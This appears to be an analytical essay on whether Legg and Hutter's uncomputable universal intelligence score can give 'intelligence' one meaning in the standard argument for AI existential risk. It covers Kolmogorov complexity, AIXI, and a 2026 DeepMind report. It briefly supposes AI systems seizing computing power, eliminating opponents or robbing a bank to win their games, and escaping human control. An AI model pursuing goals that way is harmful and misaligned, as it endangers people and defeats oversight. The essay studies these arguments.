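# Can an uncomputable measure of intelligence support claims about real AI systems?

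## Why AI risk arguments need one meaning of intelligence, and the Legg–Hutter definition

The Legg–Hutter score, also called universal intelligence, is a mathematical definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It applies to any agent, meaning any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An agent's score, written Υ (capital upsilon), cannot be calculated by any computer program. It is roughly the sum of the rewards the agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

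Computer scientists treat the score mainly as a theoretical ideal, but it may also be useful in philosophy. Critics of a well-known argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity say that "intelligence" means one thing in one premise and something else in another. Defining the word with a formula would give it the same meaning in every premise, but it is less clear whether this helps when nobody can compute the formula's value.

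### The standard argument and the charge against it

The argument grew out of a 1965 remark by the statistician I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine far better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better machine, which would build a better one still. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) analyzes this "intelligence explosion" in philosophical depth. Such an explosion would be welcome if great intelligence brought good intentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) holds instead that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips.

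Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, put these claims together and got what they call the standard argument:

The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans could not control it. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion drawn from these two premises is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

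They think both premises are true, but on different readings of "intelligence". The singularity claim relies on general intelligence of the human sort, but more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An argument whose key word changes meaning between premises equivocates, so its conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true.

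Müller and Cannon test whether the argument could use one meaning of intelligence throughout, trying each of the two in turn. If the orthogonality thesis is about general intelligence, it looks doubtful. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, including for ethical reasons, and a mind that outdid humans at nearly everything should be able to do the same. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not help, because orthogonality would then hold only for that part.

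If the singularity claim is instead about instrumental intelligence, it no longer implies danger. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people do without threatening anyone, because they know nothing beyond the game. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to recognize that it could win more often by seizing computing power or getting rid of its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps having to work out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that could think like the general might be dangerous, but they see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether chess matters. Defenders of the standard argument accept that a vastly improved Go program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but they must also suppose that it could never think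 that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find no principled basis for allowing the first thought and ruling out the second.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not lead a machine to better goals. The other is to hold that a machine might see that its goals were bad but have no motive to change them. They reply that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified the relativism in the first claim, and that the second would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

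Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since it is hard to name any mental skill that does not serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could think about ethics, but it would decide whether to give up paperclips by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always carry on. Häggström concedes that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel bound to act on, a possibility Häggström doubts but does not rule out.

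### Why a formula looks like a remedy

Müller and Cannon conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough for the singularity claim and instrumental enough for the orthogonality thesis. The Legg–Hutter definition is an obvious candidate for a counterexample. Its informal version is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Müller and Cannon quote this as an example of instrumental intelligence, which it is, because the agent takes its goals as given. But Legg and Hutter make the range of environments as wide as they reasonably can, and this provides much of what Müller and Cannon wanted from generality. In many of the environments a computer could simulate, an agent does better if it stops playing chess and does something else, and an agent that only plays chess loses reward in all of them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would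 get a very low score because it does superbly in one fairly complicated environment and badly nearly everywhere else.

In the Legg–Hutter framework, the agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter remark that the goal is therefore, in a sense, fixed. An agent that wanted paperclips regardless of the reward signal would score poorly wherever something else earned the reward, however clever it was. So if the orthogonality thesis uses this score as its measure of intelligence, "any goal" has to mean "any rule for assigning reward". That version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's, and it is nearly true by definition, because a high-scoring agent is one that is good at pursuing whatever the rule rewards, humane or not.

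### The definition piece by piece

At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's policy, which Legg and Hutter write as π, is its rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history.

Their everyday example is the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, and the coins and the tossing are the environment. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, while no heads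 and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would notice after a while and change the guess.

V(μ,π) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. To keep it finite without choosing how far ahead the agent should look, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game breaks this rule because it keeps paying out dollars forever. If the prize were instead 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, a player who always guesses one head could expect a total of 1/2, one who always guesses no heads could expect 1/4, and one who guesses at random could expect 1/3.

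The Legg–Hutter score combines these totals:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ that respects the limit on reward. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its complexity in bits. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment ten bits more complex than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favour the simple ones following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers exactly and gives 58 as the next one.

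Complexity in this sense has little to do with difficulty. An environment can be very complex but very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny K, because a short program can print 0 in a loop a trillion times. For a string of a trillion fair coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. To extend K from strings to environments, Legg and Hutter put all the computable environments in a numbered list and take the K of an environment's number.

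A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure all program lengths on one fixed universal computer, the reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Any universal computer can imitate any other using an interpreter, so changing the reference machine adds at most the interpreter's length to any K. Legg and Hutter admit that the change can also affect which of two agents scores higher.

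### Solomonoff prediction and AIXI

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff prediction considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and forecasts by a weighted vote. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, the short programs that add two would probably outvote the longer ones that evaluate a polynomial fitting the same numbers. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that the forecasts converge on the correct beliefs if the data come from any computable source. Solomonoff knew that no program could carry out the method, but he still thought that it "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, 2022).

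Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, adds planning to these beliefs. At each step it weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, works through the possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights. Since that average is the Legg–Hutter score, AIXI has the highest score by definition. Hutter devised AIXI first, and Legg and Hutter derived the score from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. AIXI was also part of the debate about AI risk before Müller and Cannon joined it. In 2010 Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman used it as their general model of intelligent behaviour when they argued that superintelligence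 does not imply benevolence.

### A definition that is not yet a test

A number is computable if some program can output it to any requested precision. The square root of 2 is computable because a program can print as many decimal places as requested and then stop. A number is limit-computable if some program outputs an endless series of approximations that converge on it, even if there is no general way to tell how close the current one is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likens such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which can be interrupted at any time for a preliminary answer. These answers need not improve at each step, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out.

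To guess whether a program will ever finish running, we can start with "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But while it is still "no", we have no general way of telling whether it is right or will change later.

Kolmogorov complexity is also limit-computable, but we can't generally tell when an estimate is final, because a shorter program may still turn out to print the string. Solomonoff's forecasts are limit-computable too. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is not, but gives a limit-computable version of the agent that comes within a chosen margin of the best possible expected reward.

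Legg and Hutter say the main drawback of their definition is that K is not computable and "can only be approximated", and that they have given a definition of machine intelligence, not a practical test of it. Any test could only try an agent on a finite sample of environments, and would have flaws that the definition does not. They defend the definition by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random, in Per Martin-Löf's sense, when it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern that they miss. Legg and Hutter think it would be a mistake to define randomness as passing the tests, because somebody could then construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. They would rather keep the strong definition and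 look for better tests.

That seems a good defence of the definition, but it does less to support the claim that a particular machine is more intelligent than we are.

### What a risk argument asks of a measure

Risk arguments make different kinds of claims about intelligence. A *comparison premise* ranks systems, as in "this system is more intelligent than any human". The singularity claim contains one, since a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than people. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes both Legg and Hutter, are referring to the Legg–Hutter score when they place human-level AI and superintelligence at different points on one continuum. The score at least ranks every pair of agents. Häggström, by contrast, treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts one agent as more intelligent than another only if it is better on some dimensions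 and worse on none, which leaves many pairs unranked.

We can say quite a lot about how very simple agents rank without calculating their scores. Legg and Hutter argue from the formula that a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward will beat one that acts at random, and that a program that remembers the last two steps will in general beat one that remembers only the last. They find such rankings hard to establish for more complex agents, and they only speculate about humans. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, they wonder whether a human's score is that high compared with those of some learning algorithms. If it is not, a machine could outscore every human and still do much worse than people in the one rather complicated environment where people live.

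A *growth premise* is a claim such as "intelligence will keep rising", often at an accelerating rate. Anyone making such a claim must first specify what quantity grows, as *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues, and *Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines what it could mean for intelligence to explode. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential often depends on the measure, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). For example, if the logarithm of a quantity doubles every year, the quantity grows super-exponentially but its logarithm grows only exponentially. In a true singularity, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, and switching to the logarithm doesn't change this because the logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

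But an intelligence explosion on one measure need not be an explosion on another, and the Legg–Hutter score cannot explode. Legg and Hutter measure K on a machine where no valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. Each environment also gives a total reward of at most 1, so no agent can score above 1, however much it improves.

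A *limit premise* is a claim that nothing can be more intelligent than a particular agent. The Legg–Hutter score supports this kind of premise very well, because AIXI's top score follows from the definitions without any measurement. However, nobody can build AIXI.

The measure behind any premise should give the premise a meaning, make it true or false, and let us get evidence about which. The Legg–Hutter formula gives the sentence "system A has a higher Legg–Hutter score than any human" the same meaning wherever it appears in an argument. Philosophers call such a use univocal, and Müller and Cannon found it missing. The sentence is also true or false, provided we fix the reference machine and treat system A and each human as a policy. Uncomputability doesn't prevent the sentence from having a meaning or being true or false, just as a long string has a definite Kolmogorov complexity whether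 or not anyone ever finds the shortest program that outputs it.

Evidence about Υ is hard to get because Υ is uncomputable, so researchers have to measure something else, such as the agent's results on a sample of environments or a score that replaces K with a computable quantity. If that substitute is a good guide to Υ, the results are evidence about Υ. If nobody knows how good a guide it is, redefining "intelligence" as whatever the substitute measures would make the argument equivocate again, because the singularity claim would be about a test result while the orthogonality thesis would still be about Υ.

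## What is uncomputable about the Legg–Hutter score

The Legg–Hutter score is uncomputable in part because each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity K, and no program can compute K for every string.

### Why no program computes K

Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes any string and returns its K. We could put it inside a second program that goes through all strings, shortest first, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above 2,000. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of 2,000 bits or fewer. The second program needs 1,000 bits for computing K, perhaps 300 for the loop, and eleven for the number 2,000 in binary, for a total of a little over 1,300 bits. It would print a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is impossible, so nobody can write a program that computes K for every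 string.

The argument also holds for longer programs. If the program that computes K were a million bits long, we would search for a string whose K is above two million, and writing that larger number takes only ten more bits.

Restricting the question to some of the strings does not help much either. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) proves that a program that never gives a wrong value of K can give values for only finitely many strings. The proof is for a slightly different version of K, in which one program may be the beginning of another, but the same argument works for both.

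Gregory Chaitin showed that a similar argument limits proofs. A 1,000-bit program could search through all possible proofs for one that some particular string has a K above 2,000, and print the string if it found one. But no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print a string with a K above 2,000, so no such proof exists, as long as the axioms don't prove falsehoods. Yet we know from counting that almost every million-bit string has a K far above 2,000. We can prove that an object is simple by producing a short program for it, but past a certain point we can't prove that a particular object is complex.

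### Approaching K from above

We can still estimate K. Our first estimate is the length of a program that just quotes the string. We then run all shorter programs side by side, a few steps at a time. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate prints the string and stops, we lower the estimate to that program's length. The estimate eventually reaches K, because the shortest program that prints the string does finish. But we can't always tell when the estimate has reached K, because then we could compute K.

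Vitányi points out that this method doesn't guarantee how close its estimate is. However long we run it, and whatever margin of error we choose, the estimate is still too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

A file compressor can greatly overestimate K. An ordinary one would leave the first trillion binary digits of π about a trillion bits long, but a short program can print them. People who use compressors to estimate K have to assume that their data contain no regularities that the compressor would miss, as it does with π. Vitányi thinks this assumption is reasonable for natural data.

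Vitányi reports that several computer scientists have shown that a fast program can turn any string into a fairly short list of programs, one of which is guaranteed to print the string and to be almost as short as the shortest program that does. But we have no general way to tell which one it is, since some of the shorter candidates may never stop running.

### A ranking that reverses

The weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so lowering our estimate of K raises the weight we assign. Suppose researchers have found three environments so far, a coin game, a maze and a market, and the shortest programs they know for them take 2, 3 and 4 bits. Real programs would be much longer, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy. The researchers have measured exactly how much reward two agents, A and B, can expect in each environment.

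| Environment | Weight so far | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Market | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The weighted sum of rewards is 0.300 for A and 0.319 for B, so B is ahead. But the weights of all environments can total as much as 1, and these three account for only 0.4375. The other environments could add as much as 0.5625 to each score, so A's true score could be anywhere from 0.300 to about 0.86, and B's from 0.319 to about 0.88.

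Now suppose someone finds a program for the coin game that is one bit shorter. Its weight goes from 1/4 to 1/2, and the totals become 0.525 for A and 0.469 for B. A has overtaken B, although nobody has learned anything new about either agent. The order could reverse again, because A's lead is only 0.056 and 0.3125 of the weight is still unaccounted for. Since every agent earns between 0 and 1 in each environment, a lead is safe once it is larger than the unaccounted weight.

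### When the partial totals are a floor

In this example the totals could only go up, so 0.300 and 0.319 were lower bounds. Whether the same is true of the real score depends on which environments it includes.

Legg and Hutter admit only computable environments that give proper probabilities at every step. This excludes any program that stalls, computing forever at some point without producing the next observation. Legg and Hutter number the admissible environments, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the programs that compute proper probabilities. A program that has produced no observation for a billion steps may be about to produce one or may have stalled for good. If we count a stalled program, our total is too high, and we may never find out.

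Under the original definition, a partial total isn't a guaranteed minimum, and the score may not even be limit-computable. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that one version of Solomonoff's prediction method, which leaves out every program that stops producing output, is not limit-computable on some reference machines. The original Legg–Hutter score also leaves out such programs, so it probably has the same problem.

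The usual remedy is to let the stalling programs in. A program can list this wider class of environments, and Leike defines the score in a way that allows for it. Leike also shows that an agent's score equals the reward it can expect in a single blended environment, which combines all the others in proportion to their weights. Wyeth and Hutter prove that we can approach expected reward in such an environment from below if three conditions hold:

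- The agent is itself a program.
- Rewards are never negative, and zero is one of the possible rewards.
- If the environment stalls, the agent keeps the reward it has already collected.

Under these conditions each new piece of information can only raise the total. Finding a shorter program raises a weight, more computing time raises the probability of some history, and another round adds reward or leaves it unchanged. This fails with negative rewards, because the next round might reduce what the agent has earned. Wyeth and Hutter show that if we flip the sign of every reward, we can approach the expected reward from above but typically not from below.

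Leike's thesis proves only that the best achievable reward is limit-computable, but this is consistent with the stronger result for the Legg–Hutter score, because the thesis covers reward from any point in an agent's life. Calculating the best achievable reward after some history requires dividing by the probability of that history. We can only approximate that probability from below, and the quotient falls as the divisor rises, so the estimate can move either way. The Legg–Hutter score is calculated from the very beginning, before there is any history to divide by.

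The condition about stalling affects both what the agent prefers and whether we can approach the score from below. An older definition of expected reward, which Hutter used in 2005, counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike gives an example with two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, and the other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the older definition the agent prefers the tiny reward, because the reward of 1 doesn't count. That definition also rules out the approach from below, because we have to subtract rewards already counted whenever a program stalls.

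So on the wider definition, a continued search gives better and better lower bounds on a computable agent's score, but no useful upper bound. To show that one agent outscores another, we need a lower bound on the first agent's score that is higher than an upper bound on the second's.

### AIXI is harder to compute than its score

AIXI is an agent, not a score, and a separate argument shows that it is uncomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this for every choice of reference machine.

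Suppose AIXI were a program. Then somebody could write an environment that runs a copy of AIXI, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. This environment would also be a program, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w from the start. In this environment, AIXI would always match its copy and receive no reward. Its forecasts of its own rewards become accurate with experience, so the reward it expects from continuing to match the copy would eventually fall below w times the maximum. But the environment would have fitted everything that had happened, so its weight would still be at least w, and the expected reward of any other action would be at least w times the maximum. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to act differently from its copy, which is impossible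 because they are the same program. AIXI therefore can't be a program.

AIXI isn't limit-computable either, because actions can tie. If one action is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, our estimates of the two will eventually separate, and we will name the right action from then on. If both are worth exactly 0.5, our estimates may keep overtaking each other, so our answer may keep changing forever. Accepting any action whose value is within a chosen margin of the best gives the limit-computable version of AIXI, but only if the agent keeps the rewards it collects before an environment stalls. Under the older definition, with an unlimited future, the paper constructs a reference machine on which even near-optimal agents are not limit-computable.

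Something limit-computable may also be impossible to run. For one specially built reference machine, the paper shows that any agent within 1/9 of the best possible reward could be used to work out which programs eventually stop, which no program can do.

AIXI's score, the highest possible, is easier to approximate than its behavior. Wyeth and Hutter show that we can approach this score from below by estimating the scores of more and more agents in parallel and keeping the highest lower bound found so far. Leike also proves that, for any chosen margin, some computable agent scores within that margin of the maximum. For example, the agent could use a table of AIXI's actions in the early rounds, when nearly all the reward is available. Because the table is finite, some program contains it, but we have no general way to find its entries.

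These results limit what we can build or imitate. A claim that some AI system outscores every human does not involve AIXI, so the difficulty with the weights affects it but these results do not.

### Proving a comparison without computing the scores

We might be able to show that one agent outscores another without knowing either score, just as we know that a mother is older than her daughter without knowing either of their ages.

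Leike proves that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Such an agent would have the higher score whatever the weights were, so this would have been the simplest way to show that one agent scores higher than another. If two agents behave differently, there is some situation in which, say, one goes left and the other goes right. One computable environment leads to that situation and then gives the maximum reward forever for going left and nothing for going right, and another does the opposite, so each agent does better than the other in one of them.

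When Legg and Hutter rank simple agents, they say that a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward earns more than a random agent "for almost all" environments, and conclude that it has the higher score. This does not follow in general, because the few exceptions may have most of the weight. Suppose agent A earns 1 and agent B earns 0 in an environment with weight 1/2, and B earns 0.5 more than A in every other environment. The first environment puts A ahead by 0.5. The others have at most 1/2 of the weight between them, so they reduce that lead by at most 0.25, and A has the higher score even though B earns more in all environments but one.

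Some simple environments are exceptions, including one from Legg and Hutter's own paper. It is a game with two moves, up and down, that pays whenever the player's move differs from the one before. The prize halves every round. Legg and Hutter use the game to show that a table covering the last two steps is better than a table covering one. An agent that moves at random changes its move half the time, so it collects about half of the prize money. Their simple learner chooses the move with the best record 90% of the time and a random move otherwise. Once a move has paid off, the learner will mostly repeat it, which pays nothing. So the random agent should beat the learner in this game, which has a very short description.

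Legg and Hutter's conclusion is still very likely true on any natural reference machine. The learner easily beats the random agent in games that are just as simple, such as one that rewards always choosing "up". But the conclusion depends on the balance of weight among the simplest environments, which Legg and Hutter don't calculate.

Legg and Hutter's argument that a longer memory is better has a similar gap. They say that a learner that remembers two steps can adapt to anything that a learner that remembers one step can. But the two-step learner has several times as many table entries to fill, so it learns simple games more slowly. Because total reward is limited, rewards have to shrink over time, and a slow start can lose much of the available reward.

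Deep Blue's score also depends on what it does when it isn't playing chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below the simple learner because it would miss even trivial patterns. But if it repeated one move, it would earn the full reward in every environment that always rewards that move, while the learner would lose a little by experimenting.

In one case we can compare two agents exactly without computing K. Leike mentions that a suitably symmetric choice of weights gives the random agent a score of 1/2. Suppose that every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which high and low rewards are swapped. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Deep Blue is such an agent, since it would win at chess and do equally badly at a version of chess that rewards losing. If we leave aside environments that stall, Deep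 Blue and the random agent therefore have the same score with these weights.

Uncomputability doesn't rule out proving comparisons between agents, but each proof needs some special feature of the agents, such as ignoring rewards. Without one, we have to estimate the scores. If we could compute them to any stated precision, we could always tell which of two different scores was higher by computing more digits until the estimates separated. But when we can only approach the scores from below, the agent with the higher estimate today may have the lower score, and we may never be sure which is higher.

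No special feature helps us compare a large AI system with a person. They behave differently in a huge number of situations, and each would do better than the other in some environments.

### A few certified digits

We can also reduce the unaccounted weight until it is too small to overturn an ordinary lead. This means finding out what each short program does, either by running it until it finishes or by proving that it never will. No general method exists, but we can often do this for very small programs, and Vitányi notes that K may be computable for some strings this way.

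Very small Turing machines show how far we can get in deciding whether a program will stop. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules, and a machine with more states has a longer table. If we know the longest time any machine of a given size can run before stopping, we also know that any machine of that size still running after that will never stop. For machines with two symbols, the longest run is 107 steps with four states and 47,176,870 steps with five, a result proved only in 2024. With six states, the number of steps is known to be too large to write out in ordinary digits. The longest run grows faster than any computable function of the number of states.

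People have nevertheless used this sort of work to find digits of an uncomputable number. Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a program made of random coin flips will eventually stop. It is therefore a sum over programs, with shorter ones counting more, like the total of all the Legg–Hutter weights. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu worked out the first 64 binary digits of Omega for one machine, by running short programs and proving that the ones that hadn't stopped never would.

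Something similar should be possible for the Legg–Hutter score on a very simple reference machine. If we limited every environment to, say, a thousand rounds, we could calculate a computable agent's expected reward in any environment with computable probabilities without adding up an infinite series. The weights would still depend on K, however. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that AIXI remains uncomputable with a finite lifetime, in the sense that no program can take the length of the lifetime as its input and return the best policy. For any single lifetime length, the best policy is a finite table, so some program contains it, just as some program prints the first digits of any agent's score, but it is difficult to prove that we have the right program.

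We could learn little about advanced AI from the digits we could certify. The very simplest environments include one that always gives the maximum reward and one that never gives any, which Leike calls heaven and hell. Heaven adds the same amount to every agent's score, and hell adds nothing. Other very simple environments reward things like repeating a move or alternating between two, which any competent learner works out in a few rounds. Two capable agents would probably get nearly the same reward in all of these environments.

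A capable AI system and a person are more likely to differ in complicated environments. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so on its own it can change a score by no more than that. There are so many complicated environments that together they may matter a good deal, but we can't pin down their combined weight by working out what short programs do.

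## Google DeepMind's 2026 report: the score as an ideal that is never calculated

We can also use the Legg–Hutter score without calculating it, as an ideal that real systems might approach. Genewein and colleagues do this in a June 2026 report, revised in November, on how AI might develop after it reaches human level.

Google DeepMind's 2026 report describes three levels of machine intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task that interests people. In the report's example, ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The highest level, Universal AI, is AIXI.

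Google DeepMind's 2026 report takes from the Legg–Hutter score the ideas that intelligence is a continuum, that the continuum has an endpoint, and that a system can in principle get closer to that endpoint with more computing power. According to the report, the continuum makes it unnecessary to say exactly where ASI begins, as long as it is well above AGI. The report cautions, "The use of the Legg-Hutter score in our paper is not literal". The score serves as a way to think about where we end up if we judge intelligence on larger and larger classes of tasks.

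A definition can reasonably serve as an ideal that is never calculated. But we then have to ask whether each claim rests on a theorem about AIXI, on evidence about real systems, or only on the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

### How wide is a wide range?

The informal idea is enough for quite a few of the report's conclusions. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are not ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues also argue that if we could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each orders of magnitude faster than before, it would be hard to deny that we had moved from AGI to ASI. We can judge this by asking what these copies could do, without using Kolmogorov complexity.

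But the informal idea doesn't settle how wide the range has to be, and the report uses two. It defines ASI by the tasks that interest people, and Universal AI by all computable environments. Suppose the tasks that interest people had 1% of the total weight in the Legg–Hutter score. A system that went from earning half of the available reward in those tasks to earning all of it would become far more useful, but its score would rise by only 0.005. Another system could gain nearly twice as much by earning 0.01 more reward in each of the other environments, most of which nobody cares about.

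Nobody knows the real share, because the weights are uncomputable. A machine that outperforms every group of experts is probably good at learning in general, and so probably has a high Legg–Hutter score, but this is a guess about real systems and doesn't follow from the definitions.

Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of "current and future human interest". They point out that a hard restriction, which drops all other tasks, would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI optimal. Suppose a machine has two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The shortest program for such a machine rewards the left lever, and a slightly longer one rewards the right. AIXI gives the shorter program more weight, so it tries the left lever first. If people care only about machines that reward the right lever, an agent that always starts with the right lever does better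 than AIXI on every task in the restricted class.

They also mention a softer option, which keeps every environment but gives more weight to the ones we care about. Some agent is still the best possible on the new average, but it may not be the one that was best on the old average.

### What follows from the theorems

Since AIXI has the highest score and no program can be AIXI, every program scores at least slightly lower.

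This does not mean that AIXI is better at any particular task. Genewein and colleagues say that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may outperform it on a given set of benchmarks. If those benchmarks had a tenth of the total weight and the network scored 0.3 higher than AIXI on them, the network would be 0.03 ahead. We could be sure that AIXI made up at least 0.03 on other tasks, but not which ones. They add that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set of benchmarks grows to include all computable tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular finite set, however large.

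We can also use the theorems to show that some possible machine outscores us. Leike proved that for any margin, some program scores within that margin of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate every physical process. If so, human behaviour is computable, and every person scores below AIXI by some amount. Some program falls short of AIXI by less than the smallest of those amounts, so it scores higher than every human who has ever lived.

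That is a comparison premise, and we can support it without measuring anything. But it is about a program that nobody has identified, which might need more memory than we could ever build and might beat us by only a tiny amount. The singularity claim requires superintelligent AI to be a realistic prospect, and the theorem doesn't show that it is.

Comparing AIXI with real systems raises another difficulty, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone uses it. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that AIXI should be compared with a network design together with its training procedure. To assess a finished model, we should compare it with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

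Letting AIXI see the data changes what we are measuring, because AIXI then lowers the weights of environments that fit the data badly and raises others. It becomes the best agent on an average that depends on the data. A similar problem arises when we compare machines with people. We could compare an untrained network with a newborn baby, or a finished model with an adult, and the results could differ. A risk argument that uses the score in both premises has to use the same comparison in both. The singularity claim seems to need the comparison between a finished model and an adult, since it is about what the machines could do to us.

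### Approaching AIXI from below

Genewein and colleagues write that Universal AI "can only be approximated from below with more and more powerful ASIs". We approximate a number from below with a series of numbers that rise towards it. But AIXI is an agent, so we have to ask what rises.

It can't be AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI is not limit-computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent needs to be limit-computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". The version of AIXI that settles for nearly the best reward meets this requirement.

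The score can rise, as in Wyeth and Hutter's search for the highest lower bound. If we always use the agent with the highest lower bound found so far, the true scores of the agents we use must converge to AIXI's score.

The true score can drop along the way, though. Suppose we are using an agent with a lower bound of 0.30 and a true score of 0.70, and the search finds one with a lower bound of 0.32 and a true score of 0.50. We would switch and lose 0.20 of true score without knowing it. Genewein and colleagues say that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. At least for this method, we should take that guarantee to apply to the lower bound and to the long run.

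They concede that such algorithms are impractical, and that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear improvements in intelligence. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so extending the search by 100 bits means trying about 10³⁰ times as many.

Real AI systems may not be on a path of this kind. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "universal" school of AI research, which starts from agents that would need unrealistic amounts of computing power and treats feasible systems as specialisations of them. According to the paper, today's large language models are nowhere near large enough to implement such an agent without extremely clever approximations, and any such approximation would count as a new approach to AI. If that is correct, a theorem about brute-force search does not carry over to whatever engineers build instead.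 We would have to find out for each new kind of system whether it had a higher score than the last.

### What needs evidence about real systems

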